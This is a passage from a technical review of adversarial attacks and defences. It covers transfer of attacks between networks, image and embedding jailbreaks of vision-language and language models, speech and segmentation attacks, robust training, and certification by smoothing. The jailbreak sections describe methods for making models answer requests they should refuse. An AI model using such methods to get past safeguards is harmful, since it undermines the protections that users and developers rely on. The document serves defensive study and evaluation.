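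Suppose the attacker instead adds $\delta$ to the representation. The source network's output changes by $w\cdot\delta$, but the target network's output changes by $\tilde w\cdot\delta=w\cdot(Q\delta)$. For example, if $w$ is (3, 4), the most effective change of length 1 is (0.6, 0.8), which raises the source network's output by 5. If $Q$ is a quarter turn that makes the target network's weights (4, −3), the same change adds 2.4 − 2.4 = 0 to the target network's output, even though the two networks give the same output for every input.

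For an $L_2$ budget of $\epsilon$, the most effective change is $\delta^*=\epsilon w/\|w\|$. The transfer ratio is the harm to the target network divided by the harm to the source network:

$$R=\frac{w\cdot(Q\delta^*)}{w\cdot\delta^*}=\frac{w\cdot(Qw)}{\|w\|^2}=\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $Qw$. Now let $Q$ be a rotation or reflection chosen uniformly at random. The vector $Qw$ then points in a random direction, so $R$ behaves like one coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The squares of the $H$ coordinates add up to 1, so the average of each square is $1/H$, and $R$ has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt H$. When $H$ is large, $R$ is nearly normal, and the average absolute value of a normal variable with mean 0 is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times its standard deviation. The expected size of the ratio is therefore

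$$\mathbb{E}|R|\approx\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}.$$

For $H=4{,}096$, the size of the representation in many language models with seven or eight billion parameters, this is about 0.012. On average, the attack keeps a little over 1% of its strength, and half the time it pushes the target network the wrong way. Gupta and colleagues also show that the probability of a ratio of at least $t$ in either direction is at most $2e^{-(H-1)t^2/2}$. The chance of keeping even a tenth of the effect is then below three in a billion. (One of the paper's headings has the harm itself shrinking exponentially as $H$ grows. That is true of the chance of strong transfer, while the average harm shrinks only with the square root of $H$.)

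A random rotation is an idealisation. Real networks compute somewhat different functions, so attacks on the input don't transfer perfectly either. Their representations may also be much more alike than randomly rotated ones would be. If two models are fine-tuned versions of the same original, $Q$ is close to the identity and $R$ is close to 1. Many networks also apply a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, so rotating the coordinates there would change what the network computes. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than rotations and suggest studying the effects of initialisation and the order of the training data.

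### Tests on classifiers and language models

Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet18 classifiers, differing only in random seed, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Using up to seven of these as source networks, they optimised a single perturbation to give 20 images of one class a chosen wrong label, applying it either to the pixels or to the output of an internal layer. Pixel perturbations worked about as well on other networks as on the source networks, or slightly less well. Internal-layer perturbations worked on the source networks but rarely on others, though there was some transfer at the first layer. Larger budgets and more source networks did not help the internal-layer perturbations transfer.

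The pixel budgets ranged from 0.25 to 1. If pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1, even the smallest budget is about 64/255, four times the usual maximum. A perturbation that large could contain a recognisable picture of the target class, which any good classifier would detect. The contrast between pixels and layers is still informative, but the pixel results probably overstate how well imperceptible perturbations transfer.

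The researchers also tried to jailbreak language models, which means getting them to answer requests they should refuse. They optimised 80 word embeddings to put in front of any prompt. These vectors don't have to match real words, so they count as changes to the representation. The embeddings almost never worked on independently developed models with the same representation size. Even on the source models, success varied a lot between random seeds, so some of the failures to transfer involved attacks that were already weak.

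The same kind of attack transferred consistently among 13 versions of one three-billion-parameter Llama model, fine-tuned on three datasets for up to 800 steps. The average cosine similarity between these models' representations was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independent models. Centred kernel alignment, which compares how two models arrange a set of inputs relative to each other, was above 0.99 for the fine-tuned versions and ranged from about 0.4 to 0.99 for independent pairs. Rotating a representation doesn't change centred kernel alignment, so an independent pair that scores 0.99 on it and near zero on cosine similarity comes close to the situation in the derivation.

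### Universal images that failed to transfer

Gupta and colleagues wanted to explain a result that some of them had published in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024). For that paper, the researchers tested more than 40 open models, 18 of which they had built themselves. The models combined several image encoders, including CLIP, with language models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Vicuna families. The researchers optimised each image to work with a wide range of harmful requests, and a judge model scored the answers.

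The researchers first made images on single models, using 30 different source models, several starting images and three sets of text. Every image worked on its source model, usually within 500 gradient steps, but none worked on any other model, even one that shared the source's image encoder or language model. They then made images on three groups of eight models. Each image worked on all eight models in its group and on none outside it, and attacking eight models took about as many steps as attacking one. An image that works on many models therefore isn't necessarily exploiting something that all such models share.

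Transfer occurred only between nearly identical models:

| Relation of target to source | Transfer |
|---|---|
| Same starting weights, extra training data | Partial: score rose from about 15% to 40–60% (source: 87.5%) |
| Same model, trained for three passes over the data instead of one | Slight: about 40%, compared with 30% without an attack |
| Same starting weights, trained in two stages instead of one | None |
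| Eight very similar source models | Nearly complete, except on the two-stage model |

In two-stage training, developers train the projector alone before training it together with the language model. This was enough to prevent transfer even when the starting weights were identical. Schaeffer and colleagues failed to find transferable attacks despite serious efforts, but they stress that they do not claim such attacks are impossible.

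Gupta and colleagues then tried text attacks on 16 models from the same suite. They optimised a string of text on two models at a time, without an image, and tested it on the other 14. A single string's success rate on those 14 ranged from 0% to 100%, and was often higher when the target shared a language model with one of the two source models. They conclude that text is a vision-language model's real input, and that an image acts more like a change to the model's representation, because it reaches the language model only as vectors from the projector.

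This classification doesn't follow from their derivation. Altering a photograph changes the input to the whole system. If two vision-language models computed the same function of image and text, the altered photograph would affect both equally, whatever coordinates they used internally. The failures Schaeffer and colleagues found therefore show that the models respond differently to these images. Differences between projectors could explain this, but the derivation doesn't prove it.

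One further experiment does point to the projector. When Gupta and colleagues optimised the projector's output directly, using only the language model that follows it, the attacks transferred. They attribute this to aligned representations, yet they also found no pair of models with similar projector outputs for ordinary images. A simpler explanation is that the projector's output is the language model's input, and language models with a common origin respond to it in similar ways.

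### Why wrong descriptions transfer to commercial models

These failed attacks differ in several ways from M-Attack and its successors, which did make commercial models describe one picture as if it were another.

| | Universal images | Wrong descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Affect the answers to many different requests | Replace the content of one picture |
| Loss computed on | The language model's answer | The output of several image encoders |
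| Would an ordinary picture have the desired effect? | Presumably not | Yes, the target picture |
| Measure of success | A judge's score for harmful and helpful answers | A judge's score for the similarity of two descriptions |

The difference in goals is probably the most important factor. To get a wrong description, an attacker only has to make the encoder's output resemble its output for a real photograph. Every vision-language model learns to describe real photographs, so the attacker can rely on the rest of an unknown model to produce the description. No ordinary photograph makes a model answer requests that it would otherwise refuse, so the optimiser has to find an unusual encoder output that has this effect on a particular projector and language model. There is no reason to expect that output to affect other models in the same way.

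A shared encoder also helps perturbations transfer. Protective perturbations, for example, transfer between versions of Stable Diffusion that share one. But a shared encoder is not enough, since universal images failed to transfer even between models with the same encoder. M-Attack's loss doesn't involve a projector or language model, so its images can't overfit to either. Its success on commercial models suggests that their encoders respond to images much as CLIP does, perhaps because they learned from similar captioned pictures.

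Part of the gap between these results also comes from how success was measured. M-Attack's highest success rates rely on a loose criterion, whereas universal images had to make models answer many requests in full.

This explanation is an inference. Gupta and colleagues list three ways in which earlier transferable attacks on vision-language models differed from universal jailbreaks, and say it is unclear which difference matters most. Some attacks used images with meaningful content, some aimed only at generally toxic output, and some targeted particular examples. The optimisation methods also differ. M-Attack and AttackVLM both match encoder features, but M-Attack depends on random crops, and AttackVLM almost never worked on commercial models. To separate the effects of goal and method, researchers would have to pursue both goals on the same models, with the same crops and the same number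 of encoders.

### Speech recognisers

Speech recognisers used to look like an exception to transfer. *SoK* (2020), a survey of attacks on speech systems, found that most papers on gradient-based attacks did not test transfer, and that in those that did, it mostly failed. According to *Watch What You Pretrain For* (Olivier, Abdullah and Raj, 2022), Hadi Abdullah and colleagues tested recognisers of the DeepSpeech 2 type and found almost no targeted transfer, even between models trained with identical settings and the same random seed. The Google Voice clips made by Cisse and colleagues don't contradict this, because they only had to cause errors.

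A targeted attack on speech has to control many frames or tokens, so small differences between two recognisers can break the target sentence at many points. But *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) argues that the examples that failed to transfer from DeepSpeech may have overfitted to it, and that the robustness of the adversarial pattern may matter more than the similarity of the models. It cites CommanderSong, an attack whose examples transferred from a recogniser built with the Kaldi toolkit to the commercial service iFlytek after random noise was added during optimisation.

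Olivier and colleagues found much stronger transfer between recognisers with self-supervised pretraining. These models first learn from recordings without transcripts, for example by predicting hidden parts of the sound, and then learn to transcribe from a smaller labelled set. The researchers made targeted examples from 85 LibriSpeech recordings, with a signal-to-noise ratio of about 30 dB. They ran 10,000 steps on the summed losses of two source models, Wav2Vec2 Large and HuBERT Large, and kept the perturbation that worked best on a third model, Data2Vec Base.

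Targeted success here is one minus the word error rate measured against the attacker's target sentence, with a minimum of zero. A score of 50% means that roughly half the words were right, not that half the recordings produced the whole sentence. The table gives results for some of the 12 models that were not used to make the examples.

| Target model | Pretraining data | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
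|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT XLarge | Same as the two source models | 80.9% | 100% |
| Data2Vec Large | LibriSpeech | 66% | 100% |
| Wav2Vec2 Base | LibriSpeech | 55.7% | 100% |
| WavLM Base | Mixture of three datasets | 21.7% | 100% |
| Wav2Vec2 Large | Common Voice | 19.7% | 100% |
| Speech2Text | None | 7.3% | 63.3% |
| SpeechBrain Transformer | None | 6.5% | 90.6% |

The scores of 6% to 7% may reflect little more than common words that appear in both sentences. Untargeted attacks had a high success rate even on these models, which confirms that causing errors is much easier than controlling what they are.

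To test whether pretraining was responsible, Olivier and colleagues trained Wav2Vec2 models without it and made new examples on each model. They measured success by characters, a measure on which unrelated sentences score about 15% to 20%. Examples made on well-trained pretrained models scored 25% to 47% on other pretrained models and 7% to 11% on models without pretraining. Examples made on models without pretraining scored only 2% to 4% on pretrained ones.

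The models without pretraining were also less accurate, with word error rates of 9% and 11%, compared with 2% to 3% for the best pretrained ones. Olivier and colleagues therefore added pretrained models that had learned to transcribe from only one hour of speech (24.5% error) or ten hours (11.1%). Examples made on larger pretrained models still scored 37% to 43% on these weak models, so low accuracy doesn't explain why models without pretraining resist the attack. However, examples made on the weak models scored only 3% to 13% on larger models. Olivier and colleagues call pretraining necessary in both the source and the target, but the evidence is clearer for the target, since a source model without pretraining may fail partly because it is a weak recogniser.

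Olivier and colleagues argue that targeted transfer requires the two models to rely on many of the same features, and that self-supervised training encourages this. Their explanation fits the results for pretraining data, since the models pretrained on other recordings were harder to control. The attack's design also mattered. They left on dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network at each step, in the source models. Without it, the loss fell faster on the source but was much higher on other models. This supports the view that the older failures were partly due to overfitting.

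Fine-tuning a public model does little to protect it from perturbations made on the original. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) made untargeted perturbations on four public speech recognisers, including two versions of Whisper, and tried them on versions fine-tuned for Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. The perturbations had a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 27 dB, so their amplitude was at most about 4.5% of the speech's. The attack never queried the fine-tuned models, but it raised their average word error rate from 16.4% to 92.6%. It still worked on models fine-tuned on up to 1,000 hours of speech. Many organisations fine-tune public recognisers and keep the result private, so an attacker who can guess the original model doesn't need access to the private one.

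### Moving the features of a segmentation network

The best white-box attacks on segmentation networks often transfer poorly. SegPGD and CosPGD target pixels based on the source network's predictions, and another network may be vulnerable at different pixels. *FSPGD* (Park, Park and Shin, 2025) therefore computes its loss on features from a middle layer of the source network's encoder. The attacker still changes only the pixels, so this is not a representation-space attack in Gupta and colleagues' sense.

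Let $f_x(i)$ be the feature vector of the clean image at location $i$ and $f_a(i)$ that of the altered image. The first part of the loss rewards moving each vector away from its original direction:

$$L_{\text{ex}}=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos\big(f_x(i),f_a(i)\big).$$

The second part concerns places that look alike to the network, such as two cars on opposite sides of a street. FSPGD selects the $K$ ordered pairs of locations whose clean features have a cosine similarity above 0.5, and pushes their altered features apart:

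$$L_{\text{in}}=-\frac{1}{2K}\sum_{(p,q)}\cos\big(f_a(p),f_a(q)\big).$$

At step $t$ of $T$, the attacker maximises $\frac tT L_{\text{ex}}+\big(1-\frac tT\big)L_{\text{in}}$, so the attack first separates similar objects and ends by moving all features away from their clean values. Park and colleagues argue that ordinary attacks repeat the same pattern on every object of a class, which makes the perturbation less varied and less likely to work on other networks.

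The attacks ran for 20 steps with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table gives mIoU on VOC, in percent, for adversarial examples made on a PSPNet with a ResNet-50 encoder. DI-FGSM, a transfer attack designed for classifiers, randomly resizes the image. RP-PGD is a recent attack on segmentation.

| Attack | Source network | PSPNet, ResNet-101 | DeepLabv3, ResNet-101 | FCN, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
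| None | 80.2 | 78.4 | 82.9 | 59.8 |
| PGD | 7.7 | 54.7 | 59.4 | 45.7 |
| CosPGD | 1.8 | 56.6 | 64.4 | 46.0 |
| RP-PGD | 0.4 | 63.8 | 70.0 | 46.9 |
| DI-FGSM | 6.4 | 32.0 | 35.3 | 37.3 |
| FSPGD | 3.4 | 22.2 | 16.8 | 19.8 |

RP-PGD was the strongest attack on the source network but the weakest on all three targets. FSPGD transferred much better than the other attacks, though the theory about similar objects explains only part of its advantage. $L_{\text{ex}}$ worked well alone, while $L_{\text{in}}$ was weak. Combining them with equal weights was no better than using $L_{\text{ex}}$ alone. Results improved only when the weight shifted gradually from one to the other.

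Transfer between different types of network was weaker. On Cityscapes, perturbations made on a PSPNet cut the mIoU of a DeepLabv3 network from 67.2% to 3.3%. The scores of two transformer-based networks fell less, from 60.6% to 41.3% for SegFormer and from 68.2% to 47.3% for Mask2Former. Transfer also depended on direction, as it does for classifiers. Perturbations made on SegFormer cut the PSPNet's score from 64.6% to 10.1%, a much larger drop than in the opposite direction.

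### Keeping the label map in step

Attackers often improve transfer between classifiers by randomly transforming the image before computing each gradient, for instance by rotating it or shuffling blocks of it. Like M-Attack's random crops, this reduces overfitting to the source network. Yet these attacks have often performed badly on segmentation and detection. Liang and Pun (2026), in *A Unified Spatial Alignment Framework for Highly Transferable Transformation-Based Attacks*, traced this to the attacks' use of the original label map with the transformed image. A rotated photograph of a dog still has the label "dog", but a rotated street scene needs a label map rotated to match.

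Suppose a picture has road on the left and a car on the right, and the attack flips it. The car is now on the left, where the original label map still has "road". An untargeted attack raises the loss on the given label, so it pushes the network away from "road" at those pixels. With only two classes, this helps the network by making it more confident in "car", the right answer.

Liang and Pun apply the same spatial transformation to the labels. If $T$ is the full random transformation and $T_s$ is the part that moves pixels, the attacker averages $N$ gradients of the form

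$$\nabla_x J\big(f_s(T(x)),\,T_s(y)\big),$$

where $f_s$ is the source network, $J$ the loss and $y$ the original label map. For detection, they recalculate the corners of each box, and split a box if a block boundary cuts through it.

The perturbations for Cityscapes were made on a DeepLabv3 network with a ResNet-50 encoder, using a budget of 10/255 and ten steps. The table gives the mIoU for that network and the average for eight others, calculated from the paper's results. The eight networks have an average mIoU of 65.9% on clean images.

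| Attack | Source network, original labels | Source network, aligned labels | Eight others, original labels | Eight others, aligned labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEM (mild changes) | 1.5% | 0.9% | 9.1% | 7.3% |
| SIA (several transformations) | 6.5% | 1.8% | 15.2% | 7.2% |
| BSR (shuffled and rotated blocks) | 38.6% | 3.9% | 40.1% | 10.9% |
| I-C (noise, shuffled blocks, resizing) | 26.1% | 6.3% | 30.8% | 15.0% |

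The results fit the explanation well. Alignment helped most where the transformations moved pixels furthest, and BSR without alignment was weak even on the source network. Under SegPGD, which uses no transformations, the eight other networks still scored 35.6% on average. SegPGD was very effective on only one of them, which also had a ResNet-50 encoder and fell from 66.1% to 6.9%. SegFormer's score fell from 71.9% to only 51.5% under SegPGD, but to 8.3% under SIA with aligned labels.

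Object detectors showed the same pattern. Liang and Pun made perturbations on the small version of YOLOv5, a detector without a separate proposal stage, and tested them on other detectors using photographs from COCO. The table gives mean average precision under BSR.

| Target detector | No attack | Original labels | Aligned labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 33.7% | 19.1% | 3.8% |
| RT-DETR, a transformer | 51.9% | 29.2% | 10.4% |
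| SSD | 24.9% | 20.7% | 12.1% |

Some target models remained difficult to attack. On medical images of polyps, BSR with aligned labels and a U-Net source model cut another U-Net variant's score from 83.8% to 20.9%, but I²U-Net's only from 86.8% to 57.4%. Alignment also made targeted segmentation attacks effective, but Liang and Pun tested these attacks only on the network used to create them, so it is unclear whether an attacker could force a chosen label map on an unknown network.

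FSPGD and spatial alignment address different parts of the problem, and an attacker could combine them by computing feature losses on transformed images. The two papers don't compare their methods. Liang and Pun reached much lower scores on SegFormer from a convolutional source than Park and colleagues did, but they allowed larger perturbations and trained all their Cityscapes networks with the same software and settings, which may have made the networks more alike. SegPGD also lowered SegFormer's score by about 20 points in Liang and Pun's tests, compared with about 10 in those by Park and colleagues.

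## Training and certifying models with structured outputs

Keeping a model's weights secret protects it only partly, because adversarial examples made on one model can fool another. Defenders therefore try to make the model harder to fool. They can train it on adversarial examples, which often helps but does not guarantee robustness, or compute a certificate, a proof that no change within the perturbation budget alters the output by more than a stated amount. These proofs cover much smaller changes than the attacks in earlier sections use.

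### Adversarial training and its cost

Adversarial training looks for the weights $\theta$ that do best against the worst perturbation of each training image:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

For each batch of images, the developer attacks the current network with a few steps of PGD, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. The next batch needs a new attack, because examples that caused errors with the old weights may not do so with the new ones. Each attack step takes about as much computation as a weight update, so training with $k$ attack steps takes about $k+1$ times as much as ordinary training.

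Segmentation makes this worse because it needs more attack steps and longer training than classification. Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, found that two attack steps and 50 passes over the data, enough for a robust ImageNet classifier, gave a segmentation network no robustness. They addressed this by initialising the backbone, the main part of the network, with the weights of an adversarially trained classifier instead of the ordinary ImageNet classifier that developers usually use.

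The table gives mIoU in percent on PASCAL VOC for a UPerNet with a small ConvNeXt backbone, trained with a budget of 4/255. The attack is SEA, the paper's ensemble attack. Training compute is relative to 50 passes of ordinary training, calculated from the number of steps and passes.

| Backbone at start | Attack steps | Passes | Cost | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
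| Ordinary | 2 | 50 | 3 | 77.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Robust | 2 | 50 | 3 | 75.9 | 60.8 | 21.0 | 2.4 |
| Ordinary | 2 | 300 | 18 | 76.3 | 59.6 | 16.6 | 0.1 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 50 | 6 | 73.1 | 59.0 | 28.2 | 4.7 |
| Robust | 5 | 50 | 6 | 75.2 | 64.9 | 34.6 | 5.5 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 300 | 36 | 75.5 | 64.8 | 35.1 | 5.1 |

Starting from a robust classifier gives about the same result as six times as much training. This saves training for anyone who can download such a classifier, but the cost column omits the training of the classifier itself.

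Making the networks robust lowered accuracy on clean images by about two points on VOC and by more on ADE20K, which has 150 classes. On ADE20K, the five-step network with a robust start scored 31.7% on clean images, compared with 36.4% for a network whose adversarial training had failed to make it robust. The five-step network's score fell to 17.2% under attack at 4/255 and 4.9% at 8/255.

Croce and colleagues also tried training with the losses they had designed for attacks, and found no improvement over cross-entropy. Those losses give less weight to pixels that are already misclassified, but these are the pixels a network most needs to learn from during training.

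### How a weak test makes a defence look strong

Longer PGD attacks had already exposed part of the weakness of networks trained with DDC-AT. An appendix to *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* still lists a DDC-AT network at 23.0% mIoU under ten steps of CosPGD with a budget of 8/255, as a sign that such training can help. With 300 steps, Croce and colleagues measured 3.2% under CosPGD and 1.3% under SegPGD for the corresponding network. SEA left 0.0%, and only 0.1% even with a budget of 2/255.

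*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* ran ten attacks on 22 robustly trained models and kept the most damaging result for each image. The next table shows some results for DeepLabv3 on Cityscapes at 8/255. The scores are mIoU in percent, computed for each image and then averaged. PAdam is a form of PGD that adapts its step sizes, and here it uses plain cross-entropy as its loss.

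| Test attack | Ordinary network | DDC-AT | SegPGD training, adversarial images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.2 | 49.6 | 32.7 |
| DAG, small steps | 5.5 | 45.3 | 32.8 |
| DAG, larger steps | 1.0 | 20.8 | 32.8 |
| SEA, balanced cross-entropy | 1.7 | 2.8 | 25.5 |
| PAdam | 1.4 | 1.1 | 23.1 |
| Worst of ten for each image | 0.0 | 0.0 | 21.8 |

DDC-AT does not protect the network, though someone who tested only with the small-step version of DAG would conclude that the protection is almost complete. The network in the last column has some robustness, but its score on clean images is more than a third lower than the ordinary network's.

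The two defences differ partly in their training data. DDC-AT and the original version of SegPGD training use batches that are half clean and half adversarial, and the robustness of every model trained this way fell to nearly zero. Training only on adversarial images gave some robustness but had a major drawback. It is also not sufficient, since the network in the first row of Croce and colleagues' results was trained this way and still failed because it used too few attack steps for such short training from an ordinary initialization.

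Even a well-designed attack can overestimate a model's robustness if the metric hides errors on small objects. Researchers usually pool the pixels of all test images before computing the intersection over union (IoU) for a class. Suppose one test image contains a bird of 9,900 pixels and another a bird of 100 pixels. Under attack, the network finds 90% of the large bird and none of the small one, with no false positives. The pooled IoU is 8,910/10,000, or 89%, while the average over the two images is 45%. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* found this pattern in the models of Croce and colleagues. Under attack, the smaller model had a pooled mean IoU of 32.8% but an image-wise score of 13.2%, down from 74.1% on clean images. These models seem to preserve accuracy on large objects at the expense of small ones, which matters if the small object is a distant pedestrian.

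Not all later work on training methods uses these tests. Song and colleagues also used their EroSeg attack for training. With seven attack steps, DeepLabv3 scored 71.5% on clean VOC images, compared with 65.8% after training with PGD. The gain was smaller under attack, with scores of 39.9% after ten steps of PGD and 26.6% after 20, compared with 38.0% and 25.1% for PGD training. Both models' scores were still falling quickly when the test stopped. The training objective also adds the loss on clean images to the loss on adversarial ones, which resembles the half-and-half recipe that failed. Until someone tests these networks with SEA or a similar ensemble, their robustness is uncertain.

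### What the large benchmark found

Few developers use adversarial training, so it matters whether segmentation and detection models are becoming more robust without it. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* tested 76 segmentation models and 61 object detectors in 6,139 evaluations. Newer models score better on clean images, but their robustness has not improved at the same rate.

For segmentation, models with higher clean scores also did better under $L_2$ attacks, but not under $L_\infty$ attacks at 8/255, where nearly every model failed. For detectors, the benchmark found a strong link between clean accuracy and resistance to common corruptions such as fog, blur and noise, but no reliable link between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. A detector that resists corruptions may therefore still be easy to attack. The number of parameters mattered less than the architecture. TOOD, for instance,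 was among the least robust detectors with one large backbone and relatively robust with another.

One of the benchmark's own tests was misleading. Mask2Former appeared slightly more robust than its competitors under 20 steps of PGD, and the main text describes it as more robust than much larger models. SegPGD and CosPGD could not be run on it because it does not give a separate loss for each pixel. With 40 steps of PGD and a budget of only 2/255, Mask2Former scored 0.35% and SegFormer 3.8%, and the appendix concludes that Mask2Former is "merely harder to attack".

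### Replacing the eyes of a vision-language model

Adversarial training of a whole vision-language model would require running the language model at every attack step. But attackers often target only the image encoder, and a defender can likewise train only the encoder. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, for example, use CLIP's encoder, which was kept frozen while the other parts were trained. If a new encoder gives nearly the same output as the original for ordinary images, it can replace the original without any retraining of the language model.

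An earlier method, TeCoA, trains the encoder to match attacked ImageNet pictures to the right class names. This training covers only ImageNet's classes, so the encoder may get worse at everything else. TeCoA also measures agreement by cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the output vector, although the language model receives the vector at its full length.

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, proposed a method called FARE that uses neither labels nor text. If $\phi_{\text{Org}}$ is the original encoder, FARE trains a new encoder $\phi$ to minimise

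$$\sum_i\ \max_{\|z-x_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \big\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{Org}}(x_i)\big\|_2^2.$$

The inner attack searches for a picture $z$ near $x_i$ whose output from the new encoder is as far as possible from the original encoder's output for $x_i$. Training then reduces that distance. Because $z$ can be $x_i$ itself, a small loss also guarantees that the two encoders give similar outputs on clean images. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that the cosine similarity to any text then changes by at most twice the distance between the two outputs, divided by the length of the original output. If the original output has length 10 and the new one is 0.5 away, the similarity changes by at most 0.1.

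The training used ten PGD steps per image and two passes over ImageNet, about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. The table shows LLaVA-1.5's average score on two captioning and two question-answering datasets. This average mixes caption scores, which can exceed 100, with percentages of correct answers, so it is useful only for comparing encoders.

| Encoder and training budget | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 |
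|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 61.6 | 28.3 | 19.0 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 55.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 |

FARE loses much less performance than TeCoA on clean images and is at least slightly more robust on average. With the 4/255 version, LLaVA's caption score on COCO still fell from 115.5 to 102.4, and its accuracy on TextVQA, which asks about text in images, fell from 37.1% to 27.6%. The drop is proportionally larger on TextVQA, perhaps because a robust encoder learns to ignore fine detail such as lettering.

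The abstract of *Robust CLIP* says that stealthy attacks on users through manipulated images are "no longer possible" with the new encoder. The claim concerns targeted attacks with a budget of 4/255. In one example, an altered street scene made the original LLaVA tell the user to visit a web address, but LLaVA with FARE described the street. Untargeted attacks of the same size still cut the average score by more than half, and the attacks on commercial models described earlier used a budget of 16/255.

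Tests from 2026 are less favourable to FARE. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the image classification accuracy of the version trained at 2/255 fell from 70.6% on clean images to 44.6% at 2/255 and 18.6% at 4/255. It found TeCoA stronger on ImageNet and FARE stronger on other datasets, and it proposes an encoder, CARE, that combines the strengths of both. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) tested FARE with several attacks, including Square, which needs no gradients. Its own method, R-Adapt+, beat FARE by 10.4 percentage points under Square at 2/255 and by 8.8 at 4/255. R-Adapt+ was also 10.8 points more accurate on clean images, so part of FARE's loss there was avoidable.

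*Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) found that, under attacks of size 8/255, LLaVA failed almost completely with its original encoder but still produced relatively good captions with FARE. The paper's own method, DAFT, improved on FARE by only 1.8 points for captions and 1.4 for question answering. Changes outside the encoder may also help a little. *Pay Less Attention to Function Words for Free Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2025) combines TeCoA and FARE with a method that reduces a model's attention to words such as "the" and "of", and reports modestly lower attack success in many of its tests.

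### A proof for one label

All these scores are upper limits that a better attack could lower, whereas a certificate gives a lower limit that no attack can break. The most widely used certification method for large networks is randomised smoothing, in the form that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019. The defender runs the network on many copies of the input, each with random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ added to every pixel value, and returns the most common label.

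Suppose the network gives the winning label to a share $p$ of noisy copies. An attacker who moves the input by $\delta$ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. The worst case is a network whose decision boundary is flat and at right angles to the shift, and even then the share is still at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The label keeps its majority as long as this is above one half, so the certified radius is

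$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With $\sigma=0.25$ and $p=90\%$, the radius is 0.32. The proof uses only the network's votes, so it applies to networks of any size.

The defender can only estimate $p$ by sampling. If all $n$ noisy copies agree, the defender can be 99.9% confident that $p$ is at least $0.001^{1/n}$. The table shows the largest radius this bound allows for $\sigma=0.25$.

| Noisy copies | Lower limit on $p$ | Certified $L_2$ radius |
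|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 99.93% | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 99.993% | 0.95 |

Each copy requires a run of the network, so the last row takes 1,000 times as much computation as the first and gives a radius 2.5 times as large. More noise also enlarges the radius, but only if the network can still recognise the picture. A standard deviation of 0.25 is about 64 on a scale of 0 to 255, and a network that was not trained on noisy images would perform badly with that much noise.

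These radii are small compared with the perturbations used by the attacks in this report. A 512 × 512 colour image has 786,432 values, so an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 allows an $L_2$ change of up to 27.8, which is 29 times the largest radius in the table.

### Bounding the distance between outputs

Voting works when the outputs are labels, but noisy copies of a recording or picture may all produce different outputs. Center smoothing, which Kumar and Goldstein introduced in 2021, replaces the winning label with the centre of the outputs and bounds how far that centre can move.

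In outline, the smoothed output $c$ is the centre of the smallest ball that contains just over half of the outputs from noisy copies. The defender then finds a larger radius $r$ such that the ball around $c$ contains a share of at least $\Phi(\epsilon/\sigma)$, plus a small margin. By the same argument as before, a change of up to $\epsilon$ in the input leaves more than half of the outputs inside this ball. The altered input has its own centre $c'$, whose smallest ball also holds more than half and has a radius of at most $r$. Two sets that each hold more than half of the outputs must overlap, so the triangle inequality gives

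$$d(c,c')\le 2r.$$

For example, with $\sigma=\epsilon=0.25$ the ball must contain 84% of the outputs. If a radius of 3 is enough, no change of up to 0.25 can move the smoothed output by more than 6. For $\epsilon=0.5$ the ball must contain 97.7%, and $r$ begins to depend on rare, strange outputs. Finding the exact centre is often impractical, so a defender may choose the most central of the sampled outputs. Its ball can have twice the radius of the smallest one, and the bound becomes $3r$.

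The method works for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, such as the number of edits between two transcripts or one minus the intersection over union of two regions. But the bound is only as meaningful as the distance. If the bound guarantees that at most one word of a transcript changes, "off" can still become "on". The Lipschitz bounds for VAEs have the same weakness.

### Certifying a label map

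A segmentation map consists of labels, so a defender can run the network on noisy copies of the image and take a vote at every pixel. All the pixels share the same copies, so 100 runs produce 100 votes for each pixel. But at a few pixels, mostly at the edges of objects, the votes are split almost evenly, and these pixels would cause a certificate for the whole map to fail.

Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021) let the method abstain at such pixels. It certifies a pixel only if there is strong evidence that the leading label's share exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Every certified pixel then has the same radius, $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$, which is 0.17 for $\sigma=0.25$ and $\tau=75\%$.

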